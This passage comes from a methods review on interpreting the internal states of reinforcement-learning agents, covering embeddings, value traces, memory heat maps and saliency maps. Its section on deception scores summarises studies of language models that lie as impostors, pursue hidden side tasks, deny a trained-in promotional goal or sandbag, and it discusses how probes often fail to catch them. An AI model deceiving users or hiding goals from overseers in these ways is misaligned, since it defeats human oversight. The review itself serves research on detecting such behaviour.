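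Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single neurons that tracked a fact. They recorded 100 episodes (450,000 steps) and searched for the neuron and threshold that best predicted each fact. A neuron qualified if it was right on more than 97% of steps. One was active when the agent's teammate held the flag and inactive otherwise. This information was spread over many neurons after 45,000 training games and concentrated in this one by about 200,000. The 97% criterion is not very strict for facts true on fewer than 3% of steps, since always answering "no" would meet it. The researchers also plotted how strongly the selective neurons responded in each situation, which is more informative.

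Players in this game can see their flag status on the screen, so part of the clustering could come from the display. Saliency maps of another neuron, which tracked whether an opponent was holding a flag, are consistent with this, as the neuron was sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag and, once the flag was back, to the on-screen information. Copying the current display would not be enough to answer questions about what happened 20 frames ago or will happen 20 frames from now, and the agent's representation encoded facts about the past particularly well.

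To group behaviour, they cut the games into two-second pieces, described each piece by facts from the game engine, and sorted the pieces into 32 types, such as waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. They then marked where some of these types fell on the t-SNE map. This is a better design than naming clusters after looking at them, because the behaviour types do not depend on the activations.

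### A Kohonen map of the XLand agent

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world that generates a huge variety of tasks. An agent in XLand receives its goal as part of its input, such as putting a black pyramid either near a yellow sphere or on an orange floor. In 2021, the agent's developers mapped its internal states with a Kohonen network, which is an older method than t-SNE and works differently.

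A Kohonen network is a grid of units, in this case filling a circle. Each unit has a fixed place in the grid and a movable position in the space of activations. For every recorded state, the algorithm finds the unit with the closest position and moves it a little towards that state, and moves its neighbours in the grid by less. After many repetitions, the grid has stretched to cover the data, and adjacent units usually represent similar internal states. The developers coloured each unit by the share of its states that had some property, such as the agent holding an object.

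This has a practical advantage over t-SNE because a new state has an obvious place on the finished map, so viewers can follow the agent's internal state live during an episode. The map also works as a simple classifier. The developers counted a property as present in a module of the network if the colours alone identified it with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the map's accuracy on states with the property and its accuracy on states without it, so always giving the same answer scores only 50%.

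The developers made maps for three of the agent's modules from 30,000 episodes. The maps showed whether the agent was in a rewarding state, even though the agent never receives its reward as an input and must infer this from what it sees. They did not show the truth of every condition in the goal, which would include conditions in options the agent might not be pursuing. The developers suggest that the agent attends mainly to the option it is currently following.

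That would be interesting evidence about goals, but failing to find something on a Kohonen map is weak evidence that it is absent. The map's units move to cover the largest differences between states, so a property that affects only a few activations may not influence them, though a probe trained on that property could still find it. The developers also noticed that the map looked similar when the agent had solved one task and when it had just found a solution to another, and they described this as a "content" state. The emotional label was their interpretation of a measured resemblance between internal states at moments of success.

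### How the maps mislead

The size of a cluster on a t-SNE map is a poor measure of how much its states vary, because the algorithm adjusts the width of the neighbourhood around each point. A group with many recorded frames usually takes up a lot of room, so a large cluster may only mean that the agent spent a long time in those states. With a perplexity of 30, a frame's neighbours may all come from the moments just before and after it in the same episode. The map then contains strands that follow individual episodes, which a larger perplexity or using fewer of the recorded frames might join together.

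The gaps are even less reliable. Earlier work had proved that compact, well-separated groups appear as clusters on a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues asked about the opposite direction, whether clusters on the map imply clusters in the data, and proved that they need not. They measured separation by the silhouette score. For one point this is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means strong separation and a score near 0 almost none. For any dataset with a given average score, they showed how to construct another whose score is smaller by any chosen factor, but which has exactly the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity.

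The construction relies on adding the same constant to every squared distance, which leaves the neighbour probabilities unchanged because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. For example, if two internal states are a distance of 1 apart when they belong to the same group and 4 apart when they belong to different groups, the silhouette score for the two groups is 0.75. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$ and $\sqrt{116} \approx 10.77$, and the score falls to 0.07, but the t-SNE maps stay the same. Independent noise in hundreds of activations also adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE can find faint groups despite the noise, although the map doesn't show how faint they are.

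Small changes to the data can also change the map greatly. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were equally far apart, altered the distances by about 1%, and got strikingly different maps depending on the alterations. When they added a single point in the middle of a dataset with two groups, the groups disappeared from the map. They also found that t-SNE often places distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. This is a problem for studying an agent's goals, because the moment that reveals them may be rare, such as the only time the agent leaves a coin behind.

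Running the algorithm several times can reveal some misleading features of a map, but not all. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, made up to 1,000 UMAP maps for each of 31 datasets, using the default settings. For some datasets, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. For others, the maps hardly changed but could still be wrong. Points drawn from a single three-dimensional bell curve, which has no clusters, gave almost the same map every time, with the same spurious dense and sparse patches, because UMAP was fitting the noise in that sample.

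Even an accurate map could mislead about an agent, because its clusters may reflect something trivial on the screen. Zahavy and colleagues found several examples in Seaquest. When the score went from three digits to four, the agent's internal state jumped to a different part of the map. States in which the oxygen bar flickers because oxygen is low had their own clusters, as did the different frames of the animation that plays when the submarine is destroyed. The first states of an episode also formed separate groups, because a DQN receives several recent frames at once and the missing ones are blank at the start. The network really does respond differently to all these states, but someone who coloured the map only by value estimate might take the four-digit cluster for a new strategy.

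Clusters can also reflect how much time has passed in the episode. In the key game, the agent never has the key at the beginning and always has it late in the episode, so a map that separates early from late states will appear to separate "no key" from "key". A recurrent network could produce such a map just by encoding elapsed time.

The analyst chooses which game fact to colour the map by, so a misleading match between colours and clusters is easy to miss. With 200 facts to choose from, some will match the clusters well, either by chance or because they correlate with whatever caused the clusters. Nylund and colleagues warn about confirmation bias and multiple comparisons for similar reasons. A map coloured by a well-chosen fact looks like a discovery, and readers rarely see the colourings that showed no pattern.

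Experts also find these maps difficult. Metz and colleagues tested their tool on eight people, most of whom had trained agents. In the first round, participants often made little use of the map and relied on the reward curve and the screens instead. On the Seaquest task, four of five discovered that the agent had learned to refill its oxygen, and two of them first noticed this on the map. Only two of the five realised that the submarine needs a diver to refill.

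### Checking a map

The easiest first check is to colour the map by episode number, step number, score and the agent's position. If one of these explains the clusters, a goal may not be needed to explain them.

Next, the researcher can redo the map with several random seeds and a range of perplexities, such as 10, 30 and 100. A stable map can still be wrong, so the researcher can also change the data slightly. Nylund and colleagues did this by adding noise or leaving out some of the points, then aligning the resulting maps and taking the median position of each point. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the spurious patterns without much loss of quality. For recordings of games, it makes more sense to leave out whole episodes than single frames, for the same reason as when splitting data for a probe.

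A map of the raw screens, made with the same settings, shows which clusters were already present in the screen images. Metz and colleagues' tool puts the two maps side by side and connects the dots for the same step. The most informative dots are those whose neighbours differ between the maps. In Seaquest, having a diver on board changes only a few pixels, so states with and without one should be mixed together on a map of the screens. If they are, the network produced the separation between them in its last hidden layer.

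The clustering might still not be the result of training. A third map, made from the untrained network on the same frames, tests for this. Jaderberg and colleagues included an untrained network in their comparison of probes, but the t-SNE map they set beside the main agent's came from the weaker trained agent. Comparing two trained agents can show that one has clearer clusters, but not how much of the clustering would be there without training.

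The researcher should also test the clusters in the original space. Bergam and colleagues calculated silhouette scores from the full data and drew a matrix of all pairwise distances and a dendrogram, a tree that shows how far apart groups are when they merge. These revealed the difference between a real dataset of cells and its weakly clustered counterpart, which the t-SNE maps had hidden. With an agent, it is best to define the groups on some episodes and test them on others. The researcher finds the centre of each group in all 512 dimensions, assigns each new state to the nearest centre, and checks whether the game fact that the group supposedly stands for is true of that state.

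A low score in this test means that the map exaggerated the separation, but the distinction may still affect the agent's behaviour. If one activation out of 512 recorded whether the agent had the key, it would barely change the distances between internal states, yet every move could depend on it. Maps are good at finding large differences between internal states, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most for behaviour.

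### What a cluster can mean

It is safest to interpret a cluster that passes these checks as a set of situations in which the network's activations are similar. The diver clusters in Seaquest and the flag clusters in Capture the Flag are examples. They indicate that the network distinguishes these situations from others, which it may do because they are desirable, dangerous or simply look different.

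A cluster may also represent a phase of play, if episodes tend to pass through it at a particular stage, as in Pacman. To check that the cluster reflects more than elapsed time, a researcher can compare episodes that reach the phase early with episodes that reach it late. In the key game, placing the key right next to the agent would let it pick up the key early. If the cluster reflects having the key, these states should still fall in it.

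Calling a cluster a subtask requires evidence about how the agent enters and leaves it. The Breakout agent stayed in the tunnel clusters until the tunnel was open, whatever the ball was doing, and then left. This suggests that finishing the tunnel ends the behaviour. An experimenter could test this by restoring a brick just before the agent breaks through. If the agent goes back to digging, the open tunnel is a goal it is pursuing. The map helps the experimenter decide what to test, but the evidence for the goal would come from the experiment.

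The hardest interpretation to establish is that a cluster represents the agent's target. The states in the cluster would have to share the place the agent is heading for and differ in other respects, such as its position and the layout of the walls. Nearly identical situations should also fall in different clusters when the agent is heading for different things. A feedforward agent's internal state depends only on the screen, so identical screens cannot produce different states. Any difference in target must come from a difference between the screens, and the map of raw screens would have to show that the clusters don't merely reflect that difference. With a recurrent agent, the experimenter can bring it to the same square by different routes, so that it has seen the key on one and the gem on the other. If the current view is the same but the internal states fall into separate clusters according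 to where the agent goes next, the difference must come from its memory. The memory might contain the target or only a trace of the route, so the test needs several routes for each target.

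## Plotting value estimates and other signals over an episode

To make a trace, the researcher plots a single number at each step, with the game's events marked along the same axis. This preserves the order in which the internal states occurred, which an embedding mostly loses.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015), the DQN paper, contains two early examples. In Breakout, the value estimate was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, with a small peak for each brick. It rose to about 21 when the ball was about to break through to the top of the wall, and passed 23 after the ball broke through. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 1 point per brick, 17 is roughly the return from clearing one brick every six steps for ever. The estimate dips after each brick because it covers only future reward.

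The Pong plot has a separate curve for each action's value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the DQN's estimate of the return if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. While the ball was approaching the agent's paddle, the values of all the actions were around 0.7. A moment later, "up" was still high but "down" had fallen to −0.9, because the agent would have missed the ball and lost the point by moving down. The agent picks the action with the highest value, so its behaviour depends only on the differences between the curves and would stay the same if 5 were added to all of them.

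Both traces show short stretches of play. To find out whether a signal generally changes at some event, the researcher has to combine many episodes, which is easy to do badly.

### Aligning episodes on an event

In the key game, the agent takes the key at a different step in every maze. Suppose that one activation is 0 until the agent takes the key and 1 afterwards, and that in five recorded episodes the agent takes it at steps 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28. Averaging the activation by step number gives the following:

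| Steps | Episodes with the key | Average activation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 16–19 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 20–23 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| 24–27 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 28 onwards | 5 | 1 | 0 |

With a few hundred episodes the average would be a smooth ramp, and it would look as if the network gradually became more certain of something. But every single episode contains a sudden switch. If $k_i$ is the step at which the agent takes the key in episode $i$, the average over $N$ episodes is

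$$\bar{s}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[t \ge k_i]$$

which is just the share of episodes in which the agent already has the key. The shape of the ramp therefore depends on how far away the keys were. The standard deviation is a useful warning here. If the activation really drifted upwards in the same way in every episode, the individual values would stay close to the average throughout.

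The solution is to count steps from the event. The researcher averages $s_i(k_i + u)$ across episodes for each offset $u$, so that $u = 0$ is the pickup in every episode and the average jumps from 0 to 1 there. The jump appears only if the researcher chooses the right event. If the activation responds to the key coming into view, which might happen 3 to 10 steps before the pickup, aligning on the pickup still produces a ramp, while aligning on the first sight of the key produces a clean switch. Trying both alignments is a good way to find out which event the signal follows.

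The plot should also show the spread, either as a band or by drawing the individual episodes as faint lines. For the standard error of the average, $N$ is the number of episodes, not frames. It helps to print how many episodes contribute at each offset. If the agent takes the key at step 12, that episode has no data at 15 steps before the pickup. The left end of the plot therefore comes from a different set of mazes than the middle, and this alone can change the shape of the curve.

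### What a jump in the value estimate means

Suppose that the key game has a discount factor of 0.99 and that the agent takes the key at step 20 and the gem, worth 10 points, at step 60. If the agent always succeeds and the critic is accurate, the value estimate at step $t$ is

$$V_t = 10 \times 0.99^{\,60-t}$$

The value estimate starts at about 5.5 and grows by about 1% per step throughout, including around the key, where it is 6.62 at step 19, 6.69 at step 20 when the agent reaches the key, and 6.76 at step 21. The agent spent the first 20 steps heading for the key, but the trace doesn't show this. A maze with no key or door and a gem 60 steps away would produce the same curve. A smooth value estimate is therefore no evidence that the key was not a target.

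For the estimate to jump, the pickup has to change the forecast. Suppose that a guard catches the agent in 40% of its attempts to take the key, which ends the episode without reward. An accurate estimate just before the attempt is then $0.6 \times 6.62 = 3.97$, and it jumps to 6.69 if the attempt succeeds. Plotting the temporal-difference error separates such jumps from the steady growth due to discounting:

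$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

In the maze without a guard, this is zero at the key. With the guard, it is $0.99 \times 6.69 - 3.97 = 2.65$ after a success and −3.97 after a failure. Weighted by their probabilities, the two values cancel out, as they must for an accurate critic. An average aligned on the pickup shows a jump of 2.65 only because it leaves out the episodes in which the guard caught the agent, so the failed attempts are worth plotting alongside it.

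A jump in an accurate estimate therefore reflects new information about future reward, and its size depends on how uncertain the outcome was. Picking up an essential key produces no jump if the agent always gets it. The estimate jumps sharply when a gem unexpectedly appears in front of the agent, even though the agent had not been heading for it. If the critic is inaccurate, as it may well be in unfamiliar levels, a jump might only reflect the correction of an earlier error.

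### Value estimates and what the policy pursues

The critic is trained to predict the training reward, so the trace forecasts that reward, whatever the agent has learned to pursue. The trace may not match the game's score either. Higher bricks in Breakout are worth more points, but Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1, so their trace roughly predicts how many bricks the agent will break.

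In an agent with an actor and a critic, the critic influences behaviour only during training, when the algorithm makes actions more likely if they turn out better than the critic predicted. After training, the program draws actions from the actor's probabilities alone. If the two are separate networks, deleting the critic at that point would not change the agent's moves, so a plot of the critic's output shows only a forecast of how well the agent will do.

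Saulières notes that some algorithms, such as A3C, learn the policy and the value function jointly. When the actor and critic also share most of a network, we have more reason to expect them to depend on the same features, although the CoinRun agent's actor and critic still learned different proxies.

Even a perfectly accurate critic may not reveal what the agent is pursuing, because it predicts the reward from whatever the agent is going to do. Suppose the gem is in the open, five steps away, and the agent first makes a 30-step detour for a useless key. The value at the start is $10 \times 0.99^{35} = 7.03$, compared with 9.51 for going straight to the gem. But the curve still rises by a steady 1% per step throughout the detour. To see that something is wrong, the researcher needs the value of the action the agent did not take. A DQN gives this value at every step. For other agents, the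 researcher can restart the game from the same point, force the other move and record what happens.

### One curve for each reward

Many games reward several things at once, and a single value estimate adds them all together. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed separating them in 2019, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. The designer divides the reward into named types $c$, and the agent learns an action value for each:

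$$r_t = \sum_c r_{c,t}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The second equation holds only if every $Q_c$ refers to the same policy. The training algorithm therefore finds the action with the highest total value in the next situation and uses it to update all the components. If each component were updated using the action best for that component alone, the values would be too high and would not add up to the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that their version converges to an optimal policy and to the correct component values, a guarantee that many earlier algorithms for divided rewards lacked.

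The separate curves show trade-offs that can't be seen in the total. Suppose the agent in the key game already has the key and can reach the gem through a short, guarded corridor or a long, unguarded one. The short corridor takes 20 steps, but the guard has a 20% chance of catching the agent after 10 steps, in which case the agent loses 5 points and the episode ends. The long corridor takes 50 steps.

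| | Gem | Guard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 6.54 | −0.90 | 5.64 |
| Long corridor | 6.05 | 0 | 6.05 |

The gem component alone favours the short corridor, but the agent takes the long one because of the guard. Juozapaitis and colleagues used differences like these to explain why an agent prefers one action to another, and looked for the smallest set of reward types that would justify the choice. Plotting the components over an episode would also show when the balance between them changes, for instance as the agent passes the guard.

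The number of curves depends on how the designer divided the reward, so two curves don't show that the agent has two goals. Listing the rewards for red and blue gems separately would add a curve without changing the total reward or the best policy. The agent has to fetch the key in every maze, but the key has no curve because taking it earns nothing. If the designer awarded 1 point for the key, it would get a curve, even if the agent would have fetched it anyway to reach the gem.

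### Heat maps of memory

A trace shows one number at each step, but a recurrent network's memory may contain hundreds. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) plots them all as a heat map. Each row is one element of the memory, each column is one step, and the colour runs from blue for negative values through grey to orange for positive ones. The agent in the paper played a version of the first-person game Doom in which it had to collect four items in a fixed order: green armour, red armour, a health pack and a soul-sphere. Taking an item out of order killed it. The agent had 128 memory elements, and an episode lasted at most 525 steps. Below the heat map, curves on the same time axis show the agent's action probabilities and facts from the game program, such as whether an item is in view.

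Three experts each spent 35 minutes exploring 20 recorded episodes. One had designed the agent and the task and had helped design the tool, so the test was hardly independent. He found two elements that stayed blue while the agent searched for the last item, and interpreted them as flags recording that the agent had taken the health pack. But they had changed four steps before the pickup, so they can't simply record it. They might respond to the health pack being close, or to the agent approaching it. Aligning the 20 episodes on both events could help decide between these explanations, and Jaunet and colleagues list alignment on events as future work.

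Another expert found an element that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange from then on. He first interpreted it as recording that the agent had seen the green armour, which fitted that episode perfectly. That episode had started with the red armour in view, but in another he looked at, no armour was in view at the start and the element was grey. He concluded that it recorded whether the agent had seen any armour, and later added that it also recorded having taken the green one.

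Some fits like this are to be expected with 128 rows. If every element switched once per episode, at a random step, the chance of a given element switching within two steps of a given event would be $5/525$, or about 1%. On average, about 1.2 of the 128 elements would then match each event by accident, but only about 0.01 would match it in two independent episodes, so a second episode is well worth checking. Real elements don't switch at random, and two that follow the same game fact will match together, but the calculation suggests that a match in one episode is weak evidence.

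The experts agreed that the agent dealt with one item at a time and stored which items it had taken, but not where it had seen the others. Two observations support this. The agent's memory did not visibly change when it came across the soul-sphere too early, and in one episode it returned to a dead end it had already escaped. This account of the agent's successive targets is plausible, but Jaunet and colleagues describe such findings as hints for hypotheses that need statistical tests outside the tool.

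Strong colours also don't prove that an element matters. Jaunet and colleagues tested an agent with 512 memory elements on a simpler Doom task. It survived for 504 steps on average with its memory intact, and for 494 when they kept only the most active half of the elements and set the rest to zero. The agent apparently had little use for hundreds of the elements shown in its heat map.

In *DynamicsExplorer*, He, Lee and colleagues (2020) tried to show which rows affect the action. Their agent tilts a circular maze to roll a ball through gates into the centre. It has 256 memory channels, which they reduced to a smaller set of principal components. For each component, they set the others to zero, converted the result back into the original channels and multiplied it by the weights of the layer that scores the actions. A heat map of these contributions to the scores is much emptier than one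 of the raw components, because many large activations hardly affect the current action. It still leaves out indirect effects, since a component that doesn't affect the current action might change the memory and so affect the action ten steps later.

To compare two episodes that run at different speeds, He and colleagues used dynamic time warping. It stretches the two time axes so that similar moments line up. With ball positions $p_i$ in one episode and $q_j$ in the other, the algorithm fills a table in which each entry is the cost of the best alignment so far:

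$$D_{i,j} = \mathrm{dist}(p_i, q_j) + \min(D_{i-1,j-1},\, D_{i-1,j},\, D_{i,j-1})$$

It then traces the path with the smallest total difference back through the table. This aligns a whole stretch of play, whereas counting from the pickup aligns only one moment. The tool can also align episodes on the memory, but that makes the two heat maps look as similar as possible by construction. Aligning on the ball is therefore better for testing whether similar situations produce similar memories.

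They tested the agent from 12 starting positions at 10 levels of friction. At low friction, the ball sometimes rolled past the gate it should have entered, mainly when it started at the top right. The expert who developed the agent was surprised that the starting position mattered. Another 300 training steps from that position alone fixed the problem, while training from random positions took around 10,000 more steps. This result is useful in practice, but it came from plotting the ball's path, not the agent's memory.

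The heat maps were less conclusive. The memories before and after the extra training were very similar until just before the overshoot, when several components diverged. He and colleagues searched all episodes for the same pattern in those components, and in each of the six closest matches the ball overshot at the same gate. They concluded that the pattern contributed to the overshoot. But the search would give the same result if those components merely recorded the ball's speed, because a fast ball overshoots. They also found two components that correlated with the ball's position and the maze's tilt near one gate, but could not extend this to the rest of the maze.

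### Deception scores in social games

For language models, researchers can trace a probe's score instead of a single activation. This is most appealing in games with hidden roles, where a player's words are a poor guide to its goals. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of one such game, *Among Us*, in which five crewmates have tasks to complete and two impostors try to kill them without getting caught. When someone reports a body, the players discuss it for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. The models receive only the rules and their role, with no examples of how to deceive.

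The probe reads a middle layer of Phi-4, a Microsoft model. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained the probe on contrasting honest and dishonest examples from outside the game. On the game, its area under the ROC curve was 0.94 for lying, which they define as intentionally stating something false, and 0.99 for deception, which includes true statements and actions meant to mislead.

Their trace covers the tokens of one prompt and response, not the turns of a game, and compares one impostor with one crewmate. Both scores rise gradually, and they move apart as the model reaches its reasoning and action. However, the plot shows a running average from the first token, which has much the same effect as averaging unaligned episodes. If the raw score switched from 0 to 1 at token 500 and stayed there, the running average would be only 0.5 at token 1,000. The gradual rise is therefore weak evidence that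 anything in the model changed gradually.

The labels are a bigger problem. Another language model, given the player's role and private reasoning, graded every step for deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the resulting label is "very correlated" with being an impostor. The player's prompt also states its role, so a probe that detected only the role would do nearly as well as one that detected deception. They also found that the probe responds to harmless uses of words like "suspicion", which presumably become more common after a murder. A deception score that rises during a game might therefore reflect the topic of conversation.

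*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses the event-aligned design for agents that work with software tools, although its training data includes deception games run in the *Among Us* environment. Some agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After every tool call, the experimenters appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and recorded how much the probe's score differed between the answers "No" and "Yes". A language model marked the first step that served the side task. In the episode they plot, the score crosses the alarm threshold at that step. The agent had its instructions from the start, so a probe that detected only the instructions would have crossed the threshold earlier.

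Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes to be false. They explicitly exclude deceptive intent and misleading truths. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso would count an impostor as deceptive if it truthfully reported where it was in order to gain trust, but Hollinsworth and colleagues would not.

They also tested whether the score depends on more than the text. Two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal that only one of them had, and a probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an area under the curve of 0.995. Another model had learned to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94% of its denials when the prompt described the user as a business customer, but only 2% when it described a free user, for whom the model behaved normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues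 suggest that with free users the model, in a sense, doesn't believe it has the goal. A jump in the score could therefore come from a change in the role the model is playing.

Other results are less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that on tic-tac-toe, deception probes tended to score higher when a model played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an area under the curve of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the deceptive episodes when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. Even that threshold is not very strict for a long game, since 50 honest turns would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm if the turns were independent. The same experiment also fed episodes played by Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed GLM's activations. The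 resulting score reflects how GLM processes text that Gemini wrote, so it can't directly measure Gemini's intentions.

A rising deception score alone therefore shows only that the internal state has become more like the states the probe learned to classify as dishonest. Before saying that an impostor knows its statement is false, a researcher should at least compare true and false statements by impostors, which keeps the role constant. If the probe's score is equally high for both, it probably reflects the role. This comparison is possible in *Among Us* because impostors sometimes tell the truth. It also needs a classifier that uses only the text, and *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that players' statements in this game are suited to linguistic analysis.

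A claim about intention goes further, because it concerns the purpose of the statement. An impostor that lies about its location to avoid ejection should stop lying, or lie differently, when the lie can no longer help, for instance because everyone in the meeting saw the murder. An experimenter could test this with pairs of meetings that differ only in what the others saw, aligning the traces at the moment the impostor starts to speak. If the false statements and the high probe scores both mostly disappear when there are witnesses, it is reasonable to say that the impostor was lying to avoid ejection. If the scores stay high while the impostor confesses, the probe was measuring something else.

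## Drawing the policy and its visual evidence on the game screen

Embeddings and traces leave out where things are in the game. To show this, researchers draw arrows or colours on the game picture itself.

### A vector field of a maze

A maze agent without memory chooses its move from the current screen alone, so an experimenter can find out what it would do on any square without waiting for it to get there. Mini and colleagues put their maze agent on each open square in turn, left the rest of the maze unchanged, ran the network once per square and recorded the action probabilities. The network has 15 outputs, but a maze has only five actions (four directions and staying put), so they added up the probabilities of outputs that lead to the same action.

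Subtracting opposite directions turns these probabilities into one net arrow for each square $x$:

$$v(x) = \big(\pi(\text{right} \mid x) - \pi(\text{left} \mid x),\ \ \pi(\text{up} \mid x) - \pi(\text{down} \mid x)\big)$$

If the probabilities are 0.6 for up, 0.3 for right, 0.1 for down and 0 for left, the arrow goes 0.3 to the right and 0.5 up, so it is about 0.58 long. The agent can't move in that direction, because every move is along the grid.

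Five probabilities that add up to 1 contain four free numbers, but an arrow has only two, so very different policies can share an arrow. For example, up 0.5, right 0.3 and staying put 0.2 gives the same arrow as up 0.6, right 0.3 and down 0.1. An arrow of zero length is the most ambiguous, because the agent may always stay put, pick any of the four directions with equal probability, or go left half the time and right half the time. The last case would be important at a fork, but the plot would show no arrow there. Drawing a separate arrow for each action avoids the problem but clutters the picture. Mini and colleagues found net arrows adequate for judging the agent's behaviour by eye.

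Mini and colleagues prefer the vector field to watching episodes because episodes are noisy. The program draws each action at random, so two episodes in the same maze can follow different routes, and the viewer has to remember what happened where. Suppose the agent takes the left branch of a fork with probability 0.6. Estimating this probability with a standard error of 0.05 takes $0.6 \times 0.4 / 0.05^2 = 96$ visits to the fork, whereas running the network once gives the exact value. Plotting the field for a maze with 100 open squares takes 100 runs of the network, as many as a single episode of 100 steps. Mini and colleagues say that the fields quickly dispelled their mistaken ideas about the agent.

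Following the arrows by eye is still an unreliable way to predict where the agent will end up, since small probabilities at many squares add up. The same recorded numbers give a better answer. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the agent reaches the cheese before some other place, such as the top-right corner. Then

$$h(x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, h(x_a)$$

where $x_a$ is the square that action $a$ leads to, and $h$ is 1 at the cheese and 0 at the corner. If the cheese is immediately to the left and the corner immediately to the right, and the agent goes left with probability 0.6, right with 0.3 and stays put with 0.1, then $h = 0.6 + 0.1h$, or about 0.67. Solving the equations for all squares together gives the result that thousands of episodes would approximate.

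A field describes one maze in one condition. The key game needs two fields, one for when the agent doesn't have the key and one for when it does. If the arrows lead to the key in the first and to the door in the second, the agent's target changes when it picks up the key. Some of the arrows will be on squares that the agent hardly ever visits, where they show how the network responds to an unfamiliar screen. Mini and colleagues published mazes they found interesting, and warn that this selection gives a somewhat slanted view. For an agent with memory, a square has no single arrow, because the move may depend on how the agent got there.

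### Saliency from gradients and from blurring

A vector field shows which way the agent goes, but not what on the screen makes it go there. Saliency maps help by marking the parts of the screen that most affect an output, such as the value estimate.

The gradient method takes the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to each pixel, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, and colours the pixel by the derivative's size. It is fast because one backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives. But a derivative measures only the effect of a tiny change. If the network detects the ball easily, dimming the ball slightly may not change the output at all, although removing it would. The pixel changes that affect the output most also tend to produce pictures that could never occur in the game, and the maps are often hard to read.

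Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred part of the screen instead. For each point $(i,j)$, they blended the current frame $I_t$ with a blurred copy of it, $A(I_t)$:

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M(i,j)$ is a soft round mask that is strongest at the point and fades over a few pixels. A ball under the mask becomes a smudge, so the network can no longer locate it precisely. A grey square would hide the ball too, but it would add edges and a colour of its own. The saliency of the point is

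$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\|^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of scores, called logits, that the network converts into action probabilities, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far with only the latest one blurred. If the blur changes three logits from 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 to 1.2, 0.9 and −1.0, the saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.4$. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel of an 80 by 80 frame, which makes 256 blurs per frame. They did the same with the value estimate in place of the logits, and coloured the actor's map blue and the critic's red.

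They used logits instead of probabilities because the maps came out sharper. However, a bright patch doesn't always mean that the region affects the agent's moves. If a blur raised all three logits by 1, the saliency would be 1.5, but the action probabilities would stay the same.

The agents had memory and played Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout far better than the human baselines. Ordinary video of Space Invaders didn't make clear whether the agent aimed at individual aliens or just fired into the crowd. The maps suggested that it aimed, because one alien lit up first in the actor's map and then in the critic's before the agent shot it. In Breakout, the critic's map was fairly inactive before tunnelling. Twenty frames later, it lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit there for the next 70 frames.

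The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and barely highlighted the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that exploits a predictable opponent. This may be right, but the method blurs only the latest frame. An agent with memory could have worked out the ball's course from earlier frames, in which case the ball would have low saliency even though the agent was tracking it.

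They also used the maps to diagnose agents that played badly. Several partly trained Ms Pac-Man agents seemed to respond to the corridors and not to the ghosts, and the researchers then noticed that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero instead of a penalty. In Enduro, a racing game, the map highlighted distant mountains instead of the car the agent needed to avoid.

### Hint pixels and 31 students

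Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on a case with a known answer. They trained agents to imitate an expert agent and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most probable action. Control agents received hint pixels with random values. After training, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games because the agents with useful hints depended on the hint pixels.

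Next, 31 students watched a hint-reading agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Without the maps, 11 students said the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 15 picked the hint-reading agent. With the maps, 18 picked the control agent and 8 picked the hint-reading agent. Five couldn't tell either time. The maps helped, but 13 of the 31 students still didn't give the right answer. A planted cue is also an easy case, because the hint pixels are separate from the game and have only one possible use. The ball, the paddle and the bricks all matter to any good Breakout agent, so a bright patch on one of them doesn't show how the agent uses it.

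### Turning saliency claims into predictions

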